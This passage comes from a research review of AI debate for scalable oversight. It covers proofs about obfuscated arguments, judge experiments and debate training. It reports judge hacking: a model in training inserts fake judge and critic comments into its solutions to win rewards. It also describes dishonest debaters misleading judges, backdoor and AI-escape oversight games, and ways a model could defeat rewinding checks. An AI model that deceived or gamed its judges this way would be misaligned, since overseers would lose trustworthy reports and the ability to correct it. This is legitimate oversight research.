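Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false at any point in this proof. Alice therefore gains no special advantage from an obfuscated argument, but Bob also gains nothing from knowing that the conclusion is false. When Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor, ρ is 2. After a thousand such splits, Bob's chance of catching her would be 1 in 2^1000. The parties would have to agree on a limit on ρ below 2, and Alice would then lose at the first split.

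Since an honest Alice never loses, one loss in any run is enough to reject her answer. The chance of catching a false claim in k runs is at least 1 − (1 − ρ^(−d))^k. This bound holds even if Alice remembers earlier runs or changes her argument between them, because the bound for each run holds whatever she does. The table gives the results for the tree of width 9 and depth 6, assuming every split has the same pattern of answers. Each run ends in at most one human judgement.

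| Aggregator and answers | ρ | ρ^6 | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, nine in favour | 1.8 | 34 | About 100 |
| Majority, six in favour | 3 | 729 | About 2,180 |
| Majority, five in favour | 5 | 15,625 | About 46,800 |
| All must hold | 9 | 531,441 | About 1.6 million |

In the last case, checking all 531,441 leaves once would take fewer judgements than FBS debate. With six in favour, FBS debate reduces the number of judgements by a factor of more than 200, to 2,180, which is still a lot for one question.

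Fewer, wider splits would reduce the number of runs needed. Three splits into 81 sub-claims also give 531,441 leaves. If 54 of the 81 are in favour, the same two-thirds majority, ρ is 54/14, or about 3.9, and ρ^3 is about 57, so about 170 runs would be enough. ρ hardly depends on the number of sub-claims if the margin stays the same, whereas each additional level multiplies the number of runs by ρ. But a vote among 81 sub-claims isn't the same argument as nested votes among nine, and a person must still be able to judge the leaves.

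These numbers also assume that the oracle never makes a mistake. If people wrongly contradicted an honest Alice in 1% of runs, she would lose about 22 of 2,180 runs. A dishonest Alice might lose only about three because of her false answers. Rejecting a claim after a single loss would then reject nearly every true claim.

### What improves on prover–estimator debate

FBS debate works for the same arguments as prover–estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier protocol only limits how much a dishonest Alice can gain on average. As recently as July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including all four inventors of FBS debate, wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary.

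Bob's job is also much simpler. He no longer has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and his strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. For nine sub-claims, he solves a linear program with at most 511 constraints, while the earlier bound on his size contained a factor of 134 million.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. This is true for Alice, who wins every run if she is honest, but only approximately true for Bob. If Alice always lies about the first sub-claim, a Bob who always picks that sub-claim will win more often than one who follows the prescribed probabilities. The theorem guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning against any Alice. After enough runs, that chance is close to 100%, and no other strategy can improve on it by much.

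Even if such a game is easier to train, as Li and colleagues expect, the training signal is still weak. With six of nine in favour, a dishonest Alice may win 728 of every 729 runs, so a developer who runs one debate per question will rarely see her lose.

### The fewest questions that can settle a claim

Could a better protocol need far fewer than ρ^d questions? To show that it couldn't, Li and colleagues combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker. The checker sees the whole argument tree, talks to Alice as much as it likes and puts m questions to the oracle. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker's error rate is at most ε whether the claim is true or false, then

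m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

For an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 657 questions with six of nine in favour, 14,063 with five, and 478,297 if all must hold. FBS debate uses about three times the minimum in the first two cases. The paper calls it "instance-optimal" because the bound applies to each tree, not just to the hardest tree of a given size.

The proof compares two worlds that the checker can hardly tell apart. For the tree with six of nine in favour, it works roughly like this:

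1. In the first world, Alice's claim is true. The six supporting sub-claims form three pairs, and reversing both members of any pair would make the claim false. The checker has to divide its questions among the pairs, so one pair receives an average of at most m/3.
2. The same is true below each member of that pair, where some pair receives at most a third of the remaining questions. Six splits lead to 2^6 = 64 leaves, about which the checker asks an average of at most m/729 questions in total.
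3. In the second world, people give the opposite answer about exactly those 64 leaves. The claim is now false, but Alice says what she would have said in the first world.
4. The checker can notice the difference only if it asks about one of the 64 leaves, and the chance of this is at most m/729. To accept the claim at least 95% of the time in the first world and at most 5% of the time in the second, it needs m/729 to be at least 0.9.

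The proof treats human judgement as a black box, and it also requires every leaf to be a different question. If nine sub-claims all depend on whether the same dataset is genuine, one answer settles all nine, so the tree needs fewer judgements than its size suggests.

The proof also takes the tree as given. The theorem therefore sets a minimum only on the number of judgements a checker needs to evaluate that argument, although Li and colleagues describe the bound as applying to the best way of splitting a claim. A different argument for the same claim might be much shorter. For example, somebody could defend the claim that 91 is not prime with a long, sensitive tree, or could just write 7 × 13.

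### Why one judgement can still be enough

The lower bound of 657 counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs one human judgement for the same tree. Bob still has to ask the oracle about every leaf, or in practice predict its answer, before he can point to a false one.

| Method, with six of nine in favour | Human judgements | What Bob has to do |
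|---|---|---|
| Check every leaf | 531,441 | Nothing |
| FBS debate, 95% chance of catching a false claim | About 2,180 | Calculate probabilities at each split |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Predict the answer to every leaf |
| Debate with a perfect Bob | 1 | Know which sub-claims are false |

One could combine the second and third methods. Bob would play through about 2,180 runs with copies of Alice, predict how a person would judge each final leaf, and ask a person only when his prediction contradicted Alice. This would take one human judgement and about 2,180 predictions instead of 531,441. The combined method is consistent with the lower bound because the predictions count as questions. But as in doubly-efficient debate, if Bob and Alice made the same wrong prediction about people, nobody would ask a person.

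The logarithmic bound from February 2026 is on the number of bits a judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed debaters who know the right answer, and their model has no human oracle. FBS debate doesn't require much reading per run either, since 20 bits are enough to name a leaf, but it needs many runs because Bob doesn't know which leaf to name. More computing power wouldn't help him, because the lower bound limits what the checker can learn from m answers, however much it computes.

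### Using what Bob already knows

In the model, Bob knows nothing about human judgement until he asks. A real Bob would have learned a lot in training about which claims tend to be false. If he picked a false sub-claim half the time at each split instead of a third, he would catch a false claim in one run out of 64. He would then need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching it, instead of 2,180.

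Bob could follow his own suspicions in half of the runs and the prescribed probabilities in the other half. The guarantee would then require twice as many runs, but it would hold even if his suspicions were worthless, as they might well be against an obfuscated argument.

Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's abilities might help, since he can solve the same problems as Alice and might be able to exploit the limits on her computation. They leave open whether either idea leads to a protocol that needs fewer than ρ^d questions.

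### Looking inside the black box

The other way past the bound is to use structure in the oracle. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows how much this can achieve. A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no opponent to point out errors.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers. The verifier tests the prover at random numbers, which are very likely to expose a false claim about the whole formula.

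This doesn't work if part of the formula is a human judgement. A person can tell from a study's description whether it has a control group, but can't say what the answer would be if the description, written in binary, contained a 17 in place of a 0 or a 1.

A result "relativises" if it remains true whatever oracle everyone has access to. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the 2018 theorem about debate does, because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge works internally. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb as long as nobody can describe human judgement mathematically.

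Chen and colleagues show what would be possible if the oracle were a low-degree polynomial, meaning one whose highest power is fairly small. Their protocol then needs one oracle query, even if all the answers must be right:

1. The model runs the computation. It encodes all the questions to the oracle in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F, and commits to both cryptographically so that it can't change them later.
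2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier chooses a random number u and asks the model for G(u) and F(u), with a proof that they match the commitments.
4. The verifier puts the question G(u) to the oracle and accepts only if the answer is F(u).

If F contains even one wrong answer, it is a different polynomial from the correct one, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. With 531,441 questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2^128 possible values of u, the probability that the two polynomials agree at a random point would be below one in 10^30.

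Any database of yes-or-no entries can take this form, so the method could check a model that answers questions from a large collection of documents. Applying it to human judgement remains speculative. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. But the protocol relies on an exact polynomial, and a learned model of human judgement would be only approximately right.

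### Spot checks without an opponent

The spot checks that Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 don't require an opponent or any special structure in the oracle. They only require that the result still hold when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues point out that this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight, so it requires more checks for some trees. With six of nine in favour at every split, as few as 64 wrong leaves out of 531,441 can reverse the conclusion. A judge who picks leaves at random needs about 24,900 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, while FBS debate needs about 2,180, because Bob never picks a sub-claim that doesn't support Alice's answer. However, spot checks don't depend on Bob's honesty.

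If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the first version of the method needs either more checks or cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by using a developer's ability to save a model's state and return to it later. The model works out its answers once. The verifier asks about one, restores the saved state and asks about another, so the model can't adapt its second answer to the first question. This resembles cross-examination in debate, but with a single model.

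With rewinding, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε even if questions depend on one another, and a cheating model succeeds at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the developer doesn't rewind, such as an external file.

Guan and colleagues prefer to avoid cryptography partly because AI is casting doubt on its assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. If these results are right, they also lead to a faster attack on the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

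They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, in a set-up inspired by the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a certain digit. Each computation queried it on many random selections of pixels and took the majority answer. The largest computation made 67 million queries, but the verifier needed a median of only about 76, with a chance of error below one in a trillion.

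This is an easy case, because the result of a single vote with a clear majority stays the same even if many answers are wrong. The verifier also had other work to do, so it saved time over running the computation directly only above about seven million queries. At the largest size, it took about an eighth as long. The model took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. But if each query were a question to a person, the human time saved would far outweigh the extra computing.

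The single-model protocols also need a complete description of the computation before they start. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way, which include many of the tasks people most want AI to help with. FBS debate needs less at the start because Alice can invent each split as she goes, but people must still be able to tell whether her sub-claims settle the claim.

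## Does a debate help the judge? Experiments, 2022–2026

The bounds on human judgements rest on the assumption that the person's answers are always right. Experiments since 2022 have tested the more basic question of whether people, or weak models standing in for them, choose the right answer more often after reading a debate. The debaters in these experiments are people or prompted models, not models trained to win.

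The judge also has a bigger job in the experiments than in the proofs, because they must read the whole exchange and decide the original question. In the proofs, the debate narrows to one small claim and the judge decides only that. We can therefore learn little from the results about how many leaves someone must check, but we can learn how reliable a single verdict is.

### Stories the judge cannot read

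To measure accuracy, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. Many have used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters read the passage, and the judge sees only what they write or quote. Guan and Hou later trained models on QuALITY.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on these questions, with people as debaters and judges. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

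Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could continue the debate by accepting a small penalty. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

For comparison, the researchers invented consultancy, the one-sided format that the 2026 rerun of the pixel experiment later used. The judge can ask questions, and the consultant gets twice as much space as a debater. The consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

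Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated the highest possible accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of four, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The judges were overconfident. A judge earned log₂(p) points, where p was the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Giving each answer 50% at the start would have earned −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where the penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.15 of the loss. Judges in consultancies were often right, but compared with a 50% guess, they lost more points on confident mistakes than they gained on right answers. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

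In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in about half of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and we can't tell from the experiment which side would benefit more.

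When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges rejected 87% of GPT-4's false cases, compared with 60% of those that people made.

Khan and colleagues obtained better results from language models in 2024. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that October, Julian Michael said that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The trend was the opposite for consultants, but he warned that the model acting as judge had believed them about 90% of the time. If half the consultants are wrong, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, so part of the contrast between debaters and consultants came from the judge's tendency to believe consultants.

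### Why hidden text favours debate

A judge who can't read the story mainly lacks information, and the debaters can supply it. If one debater says that a character died and the other quotes a later line in which she speaks, the judge can decide without any special skill. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the debaters finding the right sentence rather than from better reasoning.

This advantage depends on reliable quotations. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) applies the same design to pictures that the judge can't see, and acknowledges that an eloquent model could describe things that aren't there and lead the judge to the wrong answer.

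People supervising a stronger AI will often have all the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tested both this situation and the one where the judge lacks evidence, using nine kinds of question with 128 questions of each kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, acted as the debaters and consultants, and four models took turns as judge.

On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges, including Gemma 7B, did better when they could read the article themselves than with a debate.

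Results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where no text was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

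In a version called open consultancy, the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. It answered 71–88% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of question, but the judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who questions a single model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in a consultancy. That model isn't usually designed to be wrong half the time. A finding that debate beats consultancy can therefore mean quite different things, depending on who chose the consultant's answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, add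 that existing experiments, most of them on debate, do not generalise to other methods of oversight.

### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal proposed an explanation for the mixed results. Their judges could see all the information. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a program could check.

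One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

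The last two columns in the table come from a review of the judges' reasoning. They give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
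| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

The first three pairs improved significantly and the last two did not. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions matters if the verdicts later serve as rewards, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

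Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions:

1. The critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution.
2. The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check, instead of summarising them like testimony.

A stronger model doesn't always meet the first condition. In both pairs that didn't improve, the critic was better than the judge at solving problems but no better at recognising wrong solutions. In the other three pairs, the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's.

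The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so the results can't show whether each is necessary. The review also counted checking only where the verdict was correct. In their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the researchers report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to check.

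The improvement also depended on how good the judge was alone. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a copy of the debaters' model, the benefit of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The score with debate hardly changed, but without a critic the new judge did much better than the Qwen judge. Simpler instructions for the original judge also reduced the benefit, to 7.3 points.

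Further argument had no measurable effect. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found no significant difference between one-round and three-round debates. A second consultant didn't help either, and made the smallest Qwen judge worse, but one independent opinion from a better critic did help.

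The June update added mathematics problems, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of model and subject. This comparison can be misleading. In one of the new wins, on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, but it scored 0.750 when it saw the proposed answer without any further argument. The consultant had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers, and adding a critic only offset that effect.

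A reader of the update objected that this format isn't adversarial and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some extra help. The researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. The critic may agree with the proposer, and neither has to defend a position it believes to be false. The results are good evidence that a capable critic can help a weaker judge, but don't test whether an honest debater wins when the other is trying to deceive the judge.

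### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether a debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s concerned only research into them.

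The experiments collected 507 human judgements under five sets of rules. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

After an ordinary debate, people's accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate on one point and answered a question about a related point. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

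The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks. These judges started below 50%, so ignoring their beliefs and guessing at random would have given them more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the 57.6% result a margin of error of about ten points. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it had less to gain from abandoning false beliefs.

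The judge models mostly knew the facts already. The table shows results for people and for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
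| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |

People improved more than any model but were much less accurate than most of them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers told the models to start from a general belief, which was false in half of the cases. The five commercial models were then 50% to 54% accurate before the debate. Debate significantly improved two of them, GPT-4o to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1%, slightly better than the people did. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the instruction to hold a belief but revise it if the arguments were good enough may have confused the models.

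### Asking several judges

Asking more people can help when a single verdict is unreliable. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges and took a majority vote in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

Most of this improvement came from the debate. In the pooled data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple vote added about one percentage point. If three such judges had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have been right 66.7% of the time. Discussion didn't help, as judges were right 63.0% of the time before talking the debate over with other judges and 62.2% afterwards.

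Confidence was more useful. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would still have to pay for the many it discarded. At a threshold of 85%, only 27.6% of verdicts qualified, and 75.0% of those were right.

The number of judgements needed depends strongly on how accurate each judge is. If mistakes were independent and all questions equally hard, a majority vote of five judges with the 84% accuracy of the story debates would, by a rough calculation, be right more than 95% of the time. With an accuracy of 57.6%, reaching 95% would take about 115 judges. If most people share a false belief about a question, asking more of them makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

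Expanding a panel of model judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies of the same model that didn't need a consensus, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

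Panels of seven judges drawn from five models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

### Wider gaps in ability

The judges in most of these experiments are only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens when the gap grows. They used Elo, a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of games. Each model had a general rating, based on which chatbot answers people preferred, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of four oversight games.

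In the debate game, a model's rating as a judge tended to rise with its general ability, while its rating as a debater stayed about the same. This is encouraging because it suggests that stronger models did not become much harder to judge. But in a game about hidden backdoors in programs, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked, though they were no better hidden.

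Engels and colleagues used these ratings to model a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Adding a step makes each gap smaller but creates another chance to fail, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game. With a total gap of 400 points, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. The predicted rates were lower for wider gaps.

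Judges in the debate game were right 51.7% of the time, and picking a side at random would make them right 50% of the time, so the debate gave them almost no help. The success rate is much higher than in the other three games, but random players almost never win those. These numbers are extrapolated from lines fitted to early-2025 models that had merely been instructed to deceive, so they are better evidence that supervision gets harder than of how fast it does.

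### Could these experiments have found an obfuscated argument?

Obfuscated arguments can arise only when an argument is long enough to hide a flaw, the debaters can't find the flaw, and one of them has a reason to deceive. Most of the experiments lack at least two of these conditions.

| Experiment | Length | What the debaters could find out | Reason to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words per session | Anything in the story | A ranking by how well they convinced judges |
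| Kenton and colleagues | Three rounds | Anything in the article, if there was one | An instruction |
| Elasky and colleagues | A solution and two rounds | Whether a solution fails on a particular example | None |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 300 words per debater | Facts they had probably seen in training | An instruction |

Michael and colleagues gave their debaters the strongest incentive, but an honest debater could look up any disputed point in the story. They acknowledge that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge, and hope the judge would then stay unsure. Their judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, so this is not a safe assumption.

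Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their format. This is largely true for wrong programs, because a critic can name an input for which the program gives the wrong output, without finding the faulty line or refuting the proposer's explanation. Few wrong answers to questions about policy or research design can be refuted so briefly.

The finding that extra rounds make no difference supports the same conclusion. If the first criticism settles nearly every case, the debates never reach the deeper levels where an honest debater would have to guess. These experiments also all used some kind of free-form debate, and none required debaters to build an argument tree. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

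*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers in which experts have confirmed that the reasoning is correct or marked what is wrong with it. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixed set on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The largest has 1,266 usable examples about Python programs. Most earlier experiments recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict. With these datasets, researchers can also check whether the judge rejected an answer because of its real flaw.

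A judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. One part of the Python dataset contains only arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give a false explanation. If debaters often win with such arguments, training would reward them for finding plausible objections instead of real errors. The annotations could also show why accuracy falls on harder questions. Judges may find the debates harder to follow, or debaters may gain more from false claims.

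These datasets still don't contain obfuscated arguments as Barnes and Christiano define them. An expert marked each flaw, so a strong debater may well find it too. A direct test would need flaws that the researchers know about and the debaters can't find. The trapdoor questions that Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered could provide such flaws if the researchers kept the primes secret from both debaters.

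## Training models by debate, 2023–2026

A judge who is wrong about one debate in ten can still be useful if the debaters don't know which one. But a model trained with the judge's verdicts as rewards tries many answers and repeats what wins, so it gradually learns what makes the judge err. Suppose a judge tends to accept wrong solutions that contain the phrase "it is easy to check". If the phrase is rare in a test, this weakness barely lowers the judge's measured accuracy. During training, however, solutions with the phrase win more often, so the model uses it more and more, until it appears in almost every solution. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

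In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) measured how much more convincing a model can become without becoming more correct when it has no opponent. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems without showing its working, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different developers, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

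Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this requires a judge who can solve the problem, and debate is meant to supervise work that the judge could not do. Debate instead rewards a second model for exposing errors. That model also trains against the judge, so it may learn to persuade the judge to reject right answers.

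### The first attempts

In its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic described training versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY, the same reading questions Michael and colleagues used. The debater wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument, and the judge could not read the story. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other lost the same amount.

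Anthropic trained the judge at the same time, on the known answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The researchers found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so the rise may have come mostly from training the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained copies of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to debate, while keeping the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, fixed. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants in the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy.

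The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. For the consultants the correlation was 0.51, and they seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge.

There was little evidence that letting debaters rebut each other made judges more accurate. Judges who read a single consultant were right 68% of the time. Accuracy was 72% when the verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer, were averaged, and 75% when a judge read both together. In debate, where each side could also reply to the other, it was 77%.

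### Google DeepMind's experiment

Anthropic and Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers and measured whether the judge picked the right one. A developer will usually care more about whether the trained model's own answers improve. In August 2026 Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported on this for competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. One debate goes like this:

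1. Alice reasons privately about a question, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept her answer, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

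Alice and Bob are the same model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out questions. The debaters' model starts slightly below that score and soon passes it.

The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. They also trained a model using the true answers as the reward, to estimate the best possible result. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

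| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with the true answers peaked 4.7 percentage points higher than training with the judge alone. Debate peaked 2.1 points higher than the judge alone, recovering about 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37%. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

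### Why the peak matters less than what follows it

Developers can tell when accuracy peaks only if they have the true answers. Those who use a judge because nobody has the answers may therefore train far past the best point. In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, so the training would have appeared to be going well. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

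Kenton and colleagues followed the judge's reliability using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20, even though Alice's win rate rises from 75% to 96%.

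The MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate. In the baseline transcripts, Alice began to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a question was flawed.

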